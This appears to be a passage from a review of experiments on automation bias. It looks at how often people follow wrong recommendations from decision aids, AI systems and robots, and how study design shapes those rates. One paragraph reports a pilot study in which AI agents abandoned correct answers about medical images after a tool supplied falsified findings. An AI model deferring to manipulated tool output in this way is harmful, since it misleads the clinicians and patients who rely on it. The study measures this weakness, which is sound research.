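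Asking participants for a first answer lets researchers identify when they switch, but it may also prevent some switches. Many real systems do not ask for a first answer. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first, then confirm or change it. To estimate errors in that kind of work, researchers would do better to show the advice first and get the baseline from a separate group that gets no advice.

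In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) applied the answer-first design to AI agents. Each agent committed to an answer about a medical image and then received a false finding from a software tool. In a pilot with only 20 images, the weakest model changed to the wrong answer on 83 per cent of the images it had first answered correctly, and the strongest did so on 8 per cent.

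### How often and when the advice fails

An aid's first failure tests something different from its tenth. If the aid has been right 50 times in a row, people have had no reason to check it and may have stopped checking. By the tenth failure, those who noticed the earlier ones know that the aid makes mistakes and may know what kind.

Suppose 70 per cent of people follow the first wrong recommendation and 30 per cent follow each later one. With the same people and aid, an experiment with one wrong recommendation would give a commission error rate of 70 per cent, while an experiment with ten would give 34 per cent.

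This assumes that people find out about the failures. Someone who follows wrong advice and never learns the outcome still believes the aid has a perfect record. Yan gave no feedback, so a trainee who accepted every recommendation had no more reason to doubt the sixth wrong one than the first.

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied how a long period without errors affects how often people check a robot's work. They asked 110 people to imagine being on a 28-day safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a day trip, with videos and facts about the jungle, and a dull car journey to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth, and the cat died if the participant chose the day trip on all three days.

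| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Average trust, from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

Overall, 58 per cent of the cats died. If the robot had failed in the first week, when participants were checking almost every other day, more of them would probably have noticed in time. No group had a robot that failed early, so the experiment did not test this. Checking may also have declined partly because participants were bored with the car journey, which the researchers had made tedious on purpose.

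Before the trip, half of the participants watched a video of the robot preparing food successfully and half watched it fail. Those who saw it fail started with much lower trust (3.5, against 6.5), but after a week in which the robot worked well, the scores were closer (6.8, against 7.6). The video had no statistically detectable effect on the number of checks. Cats died for 52 per cent of those who saw the failure and 64 per cent of those who saw the success, but in a study of this size that difference could be due to chance.

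The robot made no recommendations. Participants were deciding whether to check a machine that had reported no problem, so their behaviour is closer to reliance than to compliance, and a dead cat is closer to an omission error than a commission error. The study is still relevant to wrong advice, because people who have stopped checking are also less likely to notice a wrong recommendation.

Some researchers deliberately begin with correct advice. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In their second experiment, Agudo and colleagues similarly made sure that the AI was never wrong about the first case. Seeing an AI system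 fail at the start can make people less inclined to follow it afterwards, as in studies cited by Vicente and Matute (2026) in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

Instructions can also affect the rate. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students classified images of tissue samples with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. Some read that the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time and others that it was right 80 per cent of the time. The statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to reduce how often students followed wrong suggestions. Two experiments with the same aid and the same failures could therefore report different rates because of one sentence in the instructions.

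Frequent failures give the researcher more data from each person. Yan got six wrong-advice trials from each trainee by making half of the recommendations wrong, whereas the ship-tracking experiment by Patton and colleagues produced about two per person. But an aid that is wrong half the time is a poor model of one that fails rarely, especially if people can see its mistakes. Each person can also experience a first failure only once, so measuring the response to it precisely requires more people rather than more trials per person.

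### The order of the blocks

Many experiments divide the work into blocks, some with advice and some without. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, used an unusually full sequence of these blocks. To test whether variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry predict who follows wrong advice, they selected 50 people with each of two genetic profiles.

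Participants looked at a map of military units and had 10 seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly artillery unit to engage it. In the aided blocks, a decision aid recommended a pair of units. Participants could check the recommendation by pressing a button to see the relevant distances. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

Everyone first practised, then did 50 trials without the aid, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. Their average accuracy was as follows:

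| | Trials per person | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50 | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 50 | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Aid 80% right: right advice | 160 | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Aid 80% right: wrong advice | 40 | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The unaided block measures how well people do alone, and the block with perfect advice shows how much a good aid can help. The perfect-advice block also gives everyone the same flawless run before the failures start, and participants almost never checked the aid during that block. The last block contains 40 wrong recommendations, enough to estimate a rate for each person.

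Everyone did the blocks in the same order, so the effects of advice and practice are mixed together. The low-activity group did better with wrong advice than with none, possibly because wrong advice prompted some useful checking, but more likely because the participants had improved with practice. If practice had raised both groups' unaided accuracy to 90 per cent by the last block, wrong advice would have lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in the low-activity group and 14.6 in the high-activity group. Comparing the last block with the first instead gives a gain of 2.6 points for the low-activity group and a loss of 7.1 for the high-activity group.

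The averages also combine all 40 failures, so they do not show how people responded to the first one after at least 50 correct recommendations.

The low-activity group checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often as the high-activity group, but both groups rarely checked correct ones, and at about the same rate. Participants could not know in advance which recommendations were wrong, so those who checked the wrong ones more often must already have noticed something odd about them. Checking was therefore partly a result of suspicion, not only a way to discover errors. Parasuraman and colleagues called for others to replicate the genetic finding, preferably in larger samples.

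Moving the unaided block to the end would not solve the problem. Vicente and Matute describe earlier work in which people who had worked with a biased AI system continued to make its errors when they worked alone. An unaided baseline from such people would be too high, so the estimated share of followers would be too low. In the earlier worked example, a baseline of 15 per cent gave a share of followers of 0.35. If after-effects of the advice raised that baseline to 25 per cent, the share would fall to 0.27.

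Researchers can test whether the order of aided and unaided work affects the results by running both orders. In the third experiment of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 98 people worked with a misleading AI system first and then alone, and 99 worked in the opposite order. The researchers hypothesized that working alone first would protect people against the bad recommendations. Averaging the results from both orders does not necessarily remove an order effect, because the advice may affect later unaided work more than unaided work affects the later use of advice. Using a separate group that never sees the advice avoids this problem but requires more participants.

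### Which trials count

The same data can give different rates, depending on which trials the researcher scores and how the researcher groups them. In the second judicial experiment, 32 of the 132 people who saw the AI's rating first (24 per cent) followed it on at least one of three cases where it was wrong. If each of the 32 did so once, the group followed 8 per cent of the wrong ratings it saw. Adding more wrong ratings to an experiment raises the share of people who follow at least one, even if the rate per wrong rating stays the same.

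*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) used data from three experiments to examine whether a few early trials are enough to identify the people who will comply later. In each experiment, a simulated robot scouted buildings and recommended whether the participant should put on protective gear before entering. Putting on the gear took a little time, while entering a dangerous building without it killed the participant's character and brought a large penalty.

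In the third experiment, 148 people searched 45 buildings, and the robot made its first mistake at the sixth. Gurney and colleagues tested three predictors of later compliance:

- **The first choice.** People who followed the first recommendation complied about 12 percentage points more often afterwards than those who did not.
- **The choice just after the first mistake.** People who followed the robot at the seventh building complied about 19 points more often afterwards.
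- **Average compliance up to and including that choice.** The model predicted a difference of about 31 points between someone who always complied at the first seven buildings and someone who never did.

The single choice made just after the mistake predicted later compliance about as well as the average of all seven choices. The number for the average is larger because it compares two extremes. Together with the type of explanation the robot gave, the average accounted for 22.3 per cent of the variation in later compliance. The single choice after the mistake accounted for 22.0 per cent, and the first choice for 12.5 per cent.

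The first choice predicted later compliance in both of the first two experiments, by about 9 and 4 points. Compliance during the whole first mission predicted later compliance in the first experiment, in which 198 people did three missions of eight buildings, but not in the second, in which 53 West Point cadets did eight missions of 15 buildings. The cadets had a different robot on each mission, so their behaviour with one may not have predicted how they would treat the next. The small sample may also explain the result. A questionnaire about general willingness to trust other people did not predict compliance in either experiment, and in the third experiment people with higher scores complied less.

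These results concern compliance with a robot that was usually right, so they do not identify who will make the most commission errors. In the third experiment, the robot was wrong only five times in 45. Two of those mistakes were deadly, because it failed to recommend gear in a dangerous building, and three were harmless recommendations to wear gear in a safe one. A cautious person who ignored the robot and put on the gear at every building would still match three of the five wrong recommendations, which would count as a commission error rate of 60 per cent.

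*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the choice of trials can also reverse the result of a comparison. In the experiment, 86 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with an AI system that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared alongside the photographs. In another, participants first answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

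Participants accepted wrong advice in 2.12 per cent of all decisions when the advice was shown alongside, and in 0.90 per cent when it was delayed. The delay appears to more than halve the errors only because the second figure leaves out another 1.92 per cent of decisions, in which the participant's first answer already matched the AI's wrong answer, so no advice appeared. Including these decisions raises the figure for delayed advice to 2.82 per cent, which is higher than the figure for advice alongside.

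Some participants who saw the advice alongside the task would have given the wrong answer without it too, but there is no way to identify them and take them out of the 2.12 per cent. The comparison is fairer if it includes such people in both conditions, because removing them from only one makes that condition look better than it is.

The answers participants gave before seeing the AI's advice can also serve as an unaided baseline. They chose the AI's wrong answer 26 per cent of the time in this baseline, and 28 per cent of the time when the advice appeared alongside the photographs. By the formula for separating followers from people who would have erred anyway, about 4 per cent were following the advice when it appeared with the photographs. When the advice was delayed, people who started with the right answer and then learned that the AI disagreed switched 16 per cent of the time.

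These figures are rough, because each person saw only three wrong AI answers in each condition. But people here seem to have followed wrong advice more when they had answered first, which is the opposite of the trainee-teacher results. This may be because Yan's trainees saw a recommendation every time, whereas these participants saw one only when the AI disagreed with them. An answer shown only when there is a disagreement works like an alarm, so it is harder to ignore than one that is always on the screen.

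## Do people copy a robot's wrong answers?

Adults sometimes copy a robot's wrong answer to a hard question, but they seldom copy one they can see is wrong. Children aged seven to nine sometimes copy even an obvious mistake.

### A robotic dog and nine puzzles

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested whether people follow a robot's wrong answers more readily if it did well at an earlier task, or if it behaved attentively toward them. Eighty undergraduates first worked outdoors with a 15-kilogram robotic dog, which a hidden researcher operated (a Wizard of Oz experiment).

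Each student received a two-word message in code. Ten cubes lay scattered around a 30-by-30-metre area, and five carried symbols that helped decipher the message. The student and the dog took turns searching for a cube. When the dog found one, it spun on the spot beside the cube until the student came to look.

Manor and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of four versions of the dog, which differed in two ways:

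- **Competence.** The competent dog found cubes with useful symbols. The incompetent dog found nothing or stopped at useless cubes, and located only one useful cube in the whole search.
- **Attentiveness.** The attentive dog followed the student around during the student's turns. It ran and hopped when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

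The students then solved nine puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and the solver works out the rule behind the grid and chooses the missing shape. The researchers built a large physical version with four possible answers. The dog scanned the board and stood next to the answer it recommended before the student could answer. The researchers warned students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. They gave no feedback on anyone's answers.

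The puzzles became steadily harder. The dog recommended the right answer to the first three and a wrong answer to the fourth, fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth, so that it would seem to struggle with hard problems rather than seem broken. For each student, the researchers calculated the share of those five puzzles on which the student chose the same wrong shape the dog had recommended.

Neither the dog's competence nor its attentiveness had a significant main effect on how often students followed its wrong answers, but the two factors interacted (F(1,76) = 4.61, p = 0.035). Attentiveness made little difference if the dog had been competent, but students followed an incompetent dog's wrong answers more often if it had also been attentive (p = 0.05). They followed the incompetent but attentive dog about as often as the competent ones, and Manor and colleagues concluded that attentiveness can compensate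 for poor performance.

The evidence for this is weak. The comparison between the two incompetent dogs falls exactly on the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the researchers used a strict test. Each group had only about 20 students, and each student's score was a count out of only five puzzles. In groups this small, finding no difference between the attentive but incompetent dog and the competent ones does not show that people treated them alike.

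Students' own reports fit the idea of compensation better. The same interaction was much clearer in a questionnaire after the puzzles (p < 0.001). In interviews, 68 per cent of students who worked with the attentive but incompetent dog described high trust in its abilities, compared with 30 per cent of those whose dog was neither attentive nor competent. One student trusted the dog because "it made me feel that I could count on it".

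The questionnaire also showed higher trust in competent dogs overall, but the puzzle answers showed no such difference. Skill at finding cubes is weak evidence of skill at reasoning puzzles, and every student had just watched the dog get three puzzles right. Students could therefore reasonably have given little weight to the search when deciding whether to follow the dog.

No group solved the puzzles without the dog, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the dog caused. A student who guessed at random would choose the dog's wrong shape a quarter of the time, and a student who reasoned badly might choose it more often if it was a tempting mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students chose the dog's shape on 30 per cent of the puzzles in one group and 45 per cent in another. If unaided students would have chosen it 10 per cent of the time, correcting for this gives estimates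 of 22 and 39 per cent for how often students followed the dog. If the unaided rate was 25 per cent, the estimates fall to 7 and 27 per cent.

The gap between the groups is similar in both cases, at 17 and 20 percentage points. Without a baseline, the results can't show how strongly people follow a robot, but they can still be used to compare the dogs because every student saw the same puzzles and the same wrong recommendations.

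### Asch's line test with robots

In the 1950s, the social psychologist Solomon Asch devised a test that makes the unaided baseline easy to establish. A participant sits with several people who are secretly working for the experimenter. Each person says aloud which of three lines is the same length as a fourth, and the participant answers last or near the end. The others all name the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 rounds, called critical trials, and the right line on the six neutral trials.

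People who do the test alone almost never make a mistake, so nearly all the errors on critical trials must come from the group's influence. In the formula for correcting unaided errors, p0 is therefore close to zero, and the raw rate of agreement with the wrong answer is almost the same as the share of people following it. Participants also don't need the group's help, because they can easily see the right answer. This separates normative conformity (going along with a group to be accepted) from informational conformity (treating the group's answer as evidence when unsure). The neutral trials also test whether company merely distracts people or makes them nervous, since either would lower their accuracy on those trials too.

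In *A peer pressure experiment* (2014), Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues recreated Asch's conformity test with four small humanoid robots and compared their influence with that of a human group. Participants judged the lengths of lines and answered questions about verb tenses. They conformed to the human group on both tasks, but not to the robots. They conformed more when the items were ambiguous, but even then the robots had no significant influence.

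Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested 60 adults, 20 of them alone, 20 with three people and 20 with three Nao robots, which are humanoids 58 centimetres tall. Each robot had a different name, voice and eye colour. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half to add social pressure.

With the human group, adults became significantly less accurate on critical trials but not on neutral ones, as expected if they were conforming. With the robots, they were no less accurate than when alone. Of the errors adults made with the human group, 83 per cent matched the group's answer (29 of 35, inferred from the published statistics). Since 20 people each had 12 critical trials, adults gave the group's wrong answer about 12 per cent of the time. Asch's participants did so 32 per cent of the time in his 1951 experiment.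 Vollmer and colleagues cite a review of 133 replications that found a decline in conformity since then.

In a second experiment, 21 children took the test alone and 22 took it with the robots. The University of Plymouth reported that children scored 87 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the robots. Of the errors children made on critical trials with the robots, 74 per cent matched the robots' answer.

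The 74 per cent figure is the share of children's errors that matched the robots' wrong answer, not the share of the robots' wrong answers that children copied or the share of children who copied them. The published statistics imply 48 matches among 65 errors in 264 critical trials, so children gave the robots' wrong answer on 18 per cent of critical trials. Some of them would have chosen that line anyway. If the children who worked alone divided their errors evenly between the two wrong lines, they chose the robots' line about 6.5 per cent of the time, which leaves about 12 per cent of answers that followed the robots.

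This is still good evidence that the robots influenced the children. If the children had been picking between the two wrong lines at random, only half of their errors should have matched the robots' answers. Accuracy did not fall on neutral trials, so the novelty of sitting with robots cannot explain the errors. Why the children followed the robots is less clear. An adult experimenter introduced the robots and treated them as participants, and Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that some children may have deferred to the adult's authority. No children took the test with other children, so the experiment cannot show whether robots influence them more or less than their classmates would.

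### Harder questions

The line test isolates social pressure, but it gives people little reason to show automation bias. They can judge the lines in a second or two without help, so following the robots saves no effort. An adult who ignores a robot's answer about the length of a line might still accept its answer to a difficult question.

In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) used a task with no obvious right answer. They had 30 adults play a version of the card game Dixit with three snowman-shaped robots, each 15 centimetres tall. In each round, players saw a word, such as "irony", and chose which of six whimsical drawings represented it best. Only half of the participants then saw how many players had picked each card. Everyone could change their answer before a fourth robot, shown on a screen, announced the correct card.

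On six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same plausible card, which differed from the participant's. Participants who saw the robots' choices changed their answers on 29 per cent of these rounds, compared with 6 per cent for those who did not. The 29 per cent measures conformity rather than commission errors, because the robots were right on three of the six rounds and which card was "correct" was a matter of taste.

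The participants seem to have treated the robots as a source of information. In one of the six rounds, for the word "control", all the participants chose the same card, a hand holding a tornado, and none switched to the robots' choice. When asked why they had changed answers, 69 per cent of those who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the reliability of a majority, and none mentioned peer pressure. However, they rated themselves as more pressured than the other group did, so pressure may have played some part.

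Feedback also affected whether participants conformed again. Those who changed to the robots' answer and then learned that it was right conformed on the next critical round 55 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent when they learned that it was wrong. More than half of those who had followed a wrong answer never followed the robots again. The students who worked with the robotic dog got no such feedback.

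Brandstetter and colleagues also used ambiguous items but found no conformity to robots. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. In the card game, the robots' answers were always plausible, participants could reconsider after seeing them, and the robots had some chance to establish a record of being right.

The psychologists Nicholas Hertz and Eva Wiese compared how much people conformed to agents presented as computers, robots and humans. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) summarises their work as showing that the kind of agent did not always affect conformity, but that harder questions could increase it when there was a correct answer. The kind of question may also determine whom people follow. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants conformed more to an AI when counting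 and more to a human when interpreting images.

### A robot that argues for the wrong answer

The robot in *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) gave reasons, whereas the robots in the line test only stated their answers. Forty Swedish high-school students, with an average age of almost 18, each discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a Furhat robot, a human-like head with a face projected onto it. The students had covered circuits in class.

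For each statement, the student thought silently and selected an answer on a screen. The robot then gave its answer and four arguments for it, and the student entered a final answer without feedback. The robot was right on six statements and wrong on two. The researchers chose those two because students had found them easiest in a diagnostic test a month earlier.

| Statements | Robot's answer | First answers that differed from the robot's | Changed to the robot's answer |
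|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy | Wrong | 45 of 80 | 34 (76%) |
| Four medium | Right | 55 of 160 | 46 (84%) |
| Two difficult | Right | 39 of 80 | 37 (95%) |

The robot was wrong on the easy statements, and there were only two possible answers, so any student who disagreed with it was right. In 34 of the 45 cases where students initially disagreed (76 per cent), they switched to the robot's wrong answer. The average switch rate in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, also measured as a share of initial disagreements, was far lower, at 20 per cent.

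González-Oliveras and colleagues also reported that 30 of the 40 students went along with the robot's wrong answer on both easy statements. This figure includes students who had chosen the wrong answer before the robot spoke. Of the 69 final answers that matched the robot's mistakes, 35 were students' own first answers, and students switched to the other 34 after the robot spoke.

The students may also have known less about these statements than the word "easy" suggests. Only 56 per cent of their first answers were right, compared with 66 per cent on the medium statements and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Students who were guessing had little reason to keep their first answers.

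Students switched more often as the statements became more difficult, which agrees with the earlier work on difficulty. But the robot was wrong only on the easy statements, so the design cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of wrong arguments. Students resisted the robot in 24 per cent of disagreements when it was wrong and in 12 per cent when it was right. That difference was not statistically significant, and the same design problem would make it hard to interpret even if it were.

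The researchers used each student's diagnostic test results to estimate the chance that the student would judge each statement correctly without help. The first answers of 35 students were within the range expected from the test, but the final answers of only seven were. This is strong evidence that the conversation changed the students' answers, improving them when the robot was right and making them worse when it was wrong.

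The study is weaker evidence about robots in particular. No group read the same arguments on paper, so we can't tell how much the robot's voice and face contributed. Some students may have weighed the arguments and found them convincing, rather than accepting an answer because a robot gave it.

The researchers also varied how certain the robot seemed on the four medium statements. To seem certain, it spoke faster, looked directly at the student and used phrases such as "I'm convinced"; to seem uncertain, it paused, tilted its head and hedged. Students who disagreed with the robot switched to its answer 94 per cent of the time when it seemed certain, 83 per cent when it seemed neutral and 71 per cent when it seemed uncertain. This gives some reason to expect that a confident manner makes people accept more wrong answers, but does not show it, because the robot was right on all four statements.

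Students with more experience of large language models such as ChatGPT switched to the wrong answers more often than other students (p = 0.038). However, this was one of more than 20 questionnaire items compared, and some would probably reach that level by chance. How a student responded to their first disagreement with the robot may be a better predictor of later switching. The 32 students who gave way at their first disagreement gave way in 94 per cent of later ones, compared with 58 per cent for the seven who had held firm. In the experiments by Gurney and colleagues, early choices also predicted later compliance with the simulated robot.

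### Do people copy a more human-like robot more often?

Studies conflict on whether people are more likely to follow human-like agents. Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, expected people to follow AI agents they liked, but found the reverse in four experiments. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and decided whether to change theirs. Participants who rated the agent as more human-like changed their answers less often, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025).

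The second experiment used an AI voice agent and moral choices, such as what to do about a restaurant bill that was too low. Participants preferred the human-like agent but listened more to the robotic one. In the third experiment, a game in which players can cooperate or retaliate, participants became less cooperative over time with the human-like agent but not with the robotic one. In the fourth, a self-driving car simulation, participants did not consistently obey either agent.

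Only the trivia experiment used questions with known answers, and its result is a correlation between participants' ratings of how human an agent seemed and their behaviour. Participants who thought an agent was likely to make mistakes might have both rated it as more human and ignored it more. If so, making an agent look less human would not necessarily make people follow it. The result also covers changes of answer in general, so it does not show that human-like agents cause fewer commission errors.

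*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a modest effect in the opposite direction. Participants had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from virtual robots that varied in how human they looked. They trusted the most human-like robot somewhat more than the least human-like one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI agents at once, found that making the agents more human-like did not create enough conformity pressure to robustly affect accuracy.

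These studies varied different features, including a face, a name, a voice and a style of conversation, and people might respond differently to each. The robotic dog in Manor and colleagues' experiment did not look human, but it behaved as though it cared how the student was doing. If its attentiveness did make students follow more wrong answers, a robot's behaviour can lead people to copy its mistakes even when it doesn't look like a person.

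Most of the agents in these studies appeared only on a screen or as a voice, so the results might not fully apply to robots in the same room. Holbrook and colleagues compared a physically present human-like robot with the same kind of robot on a screen and found no difference in how much people trusted its advice.

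## Do people obey a robot that directs them wrongly?

In staged emergencies and home visits, people usually do what a robot tells them, even when they have just watched it make mistakes. But the robots made most of their mistakes before giving the instruction, and the instruction was more often odd or inconvenient than clearly wrong. When a robot made obvious errors during a mock fire, some people stopped following it.

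In these experiments the robot directs a person by speaking, pointing or leading the way, and the researchers record whether the person obeys. Obedience is a commission error only if the instruction was wrong. A robot that got lost on the way to a meeting room may still have the correct location of the fire exit, so following it to the exit may be risky without being a mistake. It also matters whether the person could have known that the instruction was wrong, because failing to check is neglect only if the person had a way to check.

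### A robot guide in a mock fire

The roboticist Alan Wagner argued in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that people in a building emergency are often confused at first and may need someone to lead them out. But the directions they receive can be wrong, as at the World Trade Center in 2001, when public address announcements told evacuees to return to their desks. A guide robot could do similar harm if it led people to an exit that no longer existed.

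In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it guide them badly. The main experiment had 26 participants, recruited at Georgia Tech and paid $10 each. Nobody told them there would be an emergency.

In the experiment reported in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each participant followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It guided half of the participants efficiently, but with the other half it went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before reaching the conference room.

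The participants then completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article in a room with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

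All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected its poor guidance to make people less likely to follow it, as it had in virtual mazes. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) found that a single failure in those mazes significantly lowered trust.

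The participants probably understood the robot's directions. In the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner reports earlier design tests with 368 people. In those tests, a robot's movement alone did not communicate a direction well enough, but people easily understood instructions from a robot with several arms. Without such tests, a researcher could mistake participants' confusion for disobedience.

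It is less clear that the participants made an error. They could see that the robot had been a bad guide, but in the emergency it directed them to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway they had come in through. Walking away from the smoke towards another exit was not obviously foolish. The participants also could not check the robot's exit before setting off, because they had not seen that part of the building.

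Participants could have left through the marked doorway, which they had used to enter only minutes before. But according to Wagner, they focused on the robot, and few noticed the exit sign. Most therefore did not weigh the sign against the robot's directions. In Skitka's terms, this is closer to following a directive without checking it than to following it despite contrary information.

The experiment had no group that faced the smoke without a robot, so it doesn't show how many people would have chosen the back exit unprompted. Wagner's slides cite evidence that evacuees tend to leave through the door they entered by, which suggests that few would have. If so, the robot caused nearly all of the 26 choices. But the smoke alone might have turned some people away from the entrance.

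The two kinds of guide are also hard to compare because everyone followed. Bad guidance might have made people slightly less willing to follow without changing what anyone did. Even with 13 out of 13 people following, the true rate could be about 80 per cent. The result is good evidence that a few minutes of bad guidance did not make most people abandon the robot, but it does not establish that the bad guidance had no effect.

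### Pointing to a dark room

Robinette and colleagues then ran three small follow-up tests in which the robot failed more obviously. In the slides, Wagner calls them "broken robot", "immobilized robot" and "incorrect guidance". Five people took part in the immobilized-robot test and six in the incorrect-guidance test, which leaves five for the broken-robot test if the whole study had 42 participants. The robot stopped moving for several participants, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

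In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette gave the totals for all 42 people in the main experiment and the follow-ups. Thirty-seven followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit. Subtracting the 26 from the main experiment gives the result of the follow-ups:

| | People | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
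|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Three follow-up tests | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |

Obedience fell from 100 per cent to 69 per cent when the failures were more serious. A Georgia Tech Research Institute article gives the number of volunteers as 42 and quotes Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot, but that is true only of the 26 in the main experiment.

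The incorrect-guidance test is the most relevant to commission errors because the instruction itself was visibly wrong. The robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way into it. Robinette and colleagues reported that most people still did not choose to leave safely the way they had entered.

That majority includes both people who followed the robot's direction and people who stood beside it and waited, neither obeying the instruction nor escaping. According to the published totals, only two people waited across all the follow-ups. A majority of six is at least four, so at least two of the six must have followed the robot's direction towards the dark room, and at most two left by the marked exit.

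Six people are far too few to estimate how often people obey a visibly wrong instruction, but the two who obeyed show that some will, even when they know another way out. In a real fire, a person who refused to enter a dark room but waited beside the robot would still be in danger, and a researcher who scored only obedience would count that person as a success.

At least one of the three people who left by the marked exit was in one of the other two follow-ups, where the robot had broken down or could not move. A breakdown may therefore have been enough to make someone ignore the robot, but each test had only five people, so one person's choice changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

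### An unfamiliar exit

Wagner's group later ran a similar experiment with many more people. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning while people were taking part in what seemed to be a different experiment. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers tested 112 people under various conditions, some alone and some in groups, and reported that 95.28 per cent followed the robot's guidance.

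The percentage can't refer to all 112 people, because 106 followers would be 94.64 per cent and 107 would be 95.54 per cent. For any total up to 112, the only whole numbers that fit are 101 followers out of 106 people. The researchers probably left six people out of the calculation, perhaps because those six were in the exploratory studies that the same paper describes. This reconstruction does not apply if the figure is an average of the rates in different conditions.

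A companion paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), describes the procedure for one condition. Each participant received $50 to interact with a robot and answer questions about something they had read. An operator drove the robot throughout. An experimenter introduced the robot at the entrance to the floor, and it led the participant to a room with cubicles, where the participant sat down and began to read. After four minutes, an experimenter triggered the smoke alarms, and the robot turned towards the door and gestured with its arms for the participant to leave.

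Participants could leave by the entrance or follow the robot to an exit farther away. Both had exit signs, and the researchers gave people no reason to prefer one to the other. The robot's route was longer and less familiar, but it was not wrong, because it led to a usable exit. The robot had also guided people correctly to the reading room, so they had no reason to distrust it. Following it was compliance but not a commission error, so the 95.28 per cent does not measure how often people obey wrong instructions.

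The figure does measure the robot's influence. There was no comparison group without the robot, but the familiar entrance was closer than the other exit and just as clearly marked. If people normally leave the way they came in, few would probably have chosen the distant exit on their own.

When a single robot guided a single person, two of the 14 participants did not follow it, so 86 per cent did. If these 14 are among the 106, only three of the 92 people in the other conditions refused, so 97 per cent followed. One possible reason for the difference is that some of those people were in groups and may have followed another member instead of the robot, so the 92 people would not have made 92 separate decisions. With so few refusals, the difference may also be chance.

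The way the robots gave directions also varied between conditions. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, describe a "shepherding" robot that leads people all the way to an exit, and a "handoff" system in which three robots stand at decision points and each directs people to the next. People got out faster with several robots than with one, but waited about as long before setting off. Handoff gives people more chances to reconsider because each robot gives a new direction, while people behind a shepherding robot have to leave a guide they are already following.

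Compliance is not always high. Wagner's 2021 review describes an experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot guiding a simulated evacuation influenced only about 12 per cent of people to follow it. Outside his own group's work, Wagner knew of no other evaluation of a physical robot in an evacuation with human participants. In his group's virtual evacuations, most people followed a running crowd when it went a different way from the robot. In the single-robot condition of the later experiment, the participant had nobody else to follow.

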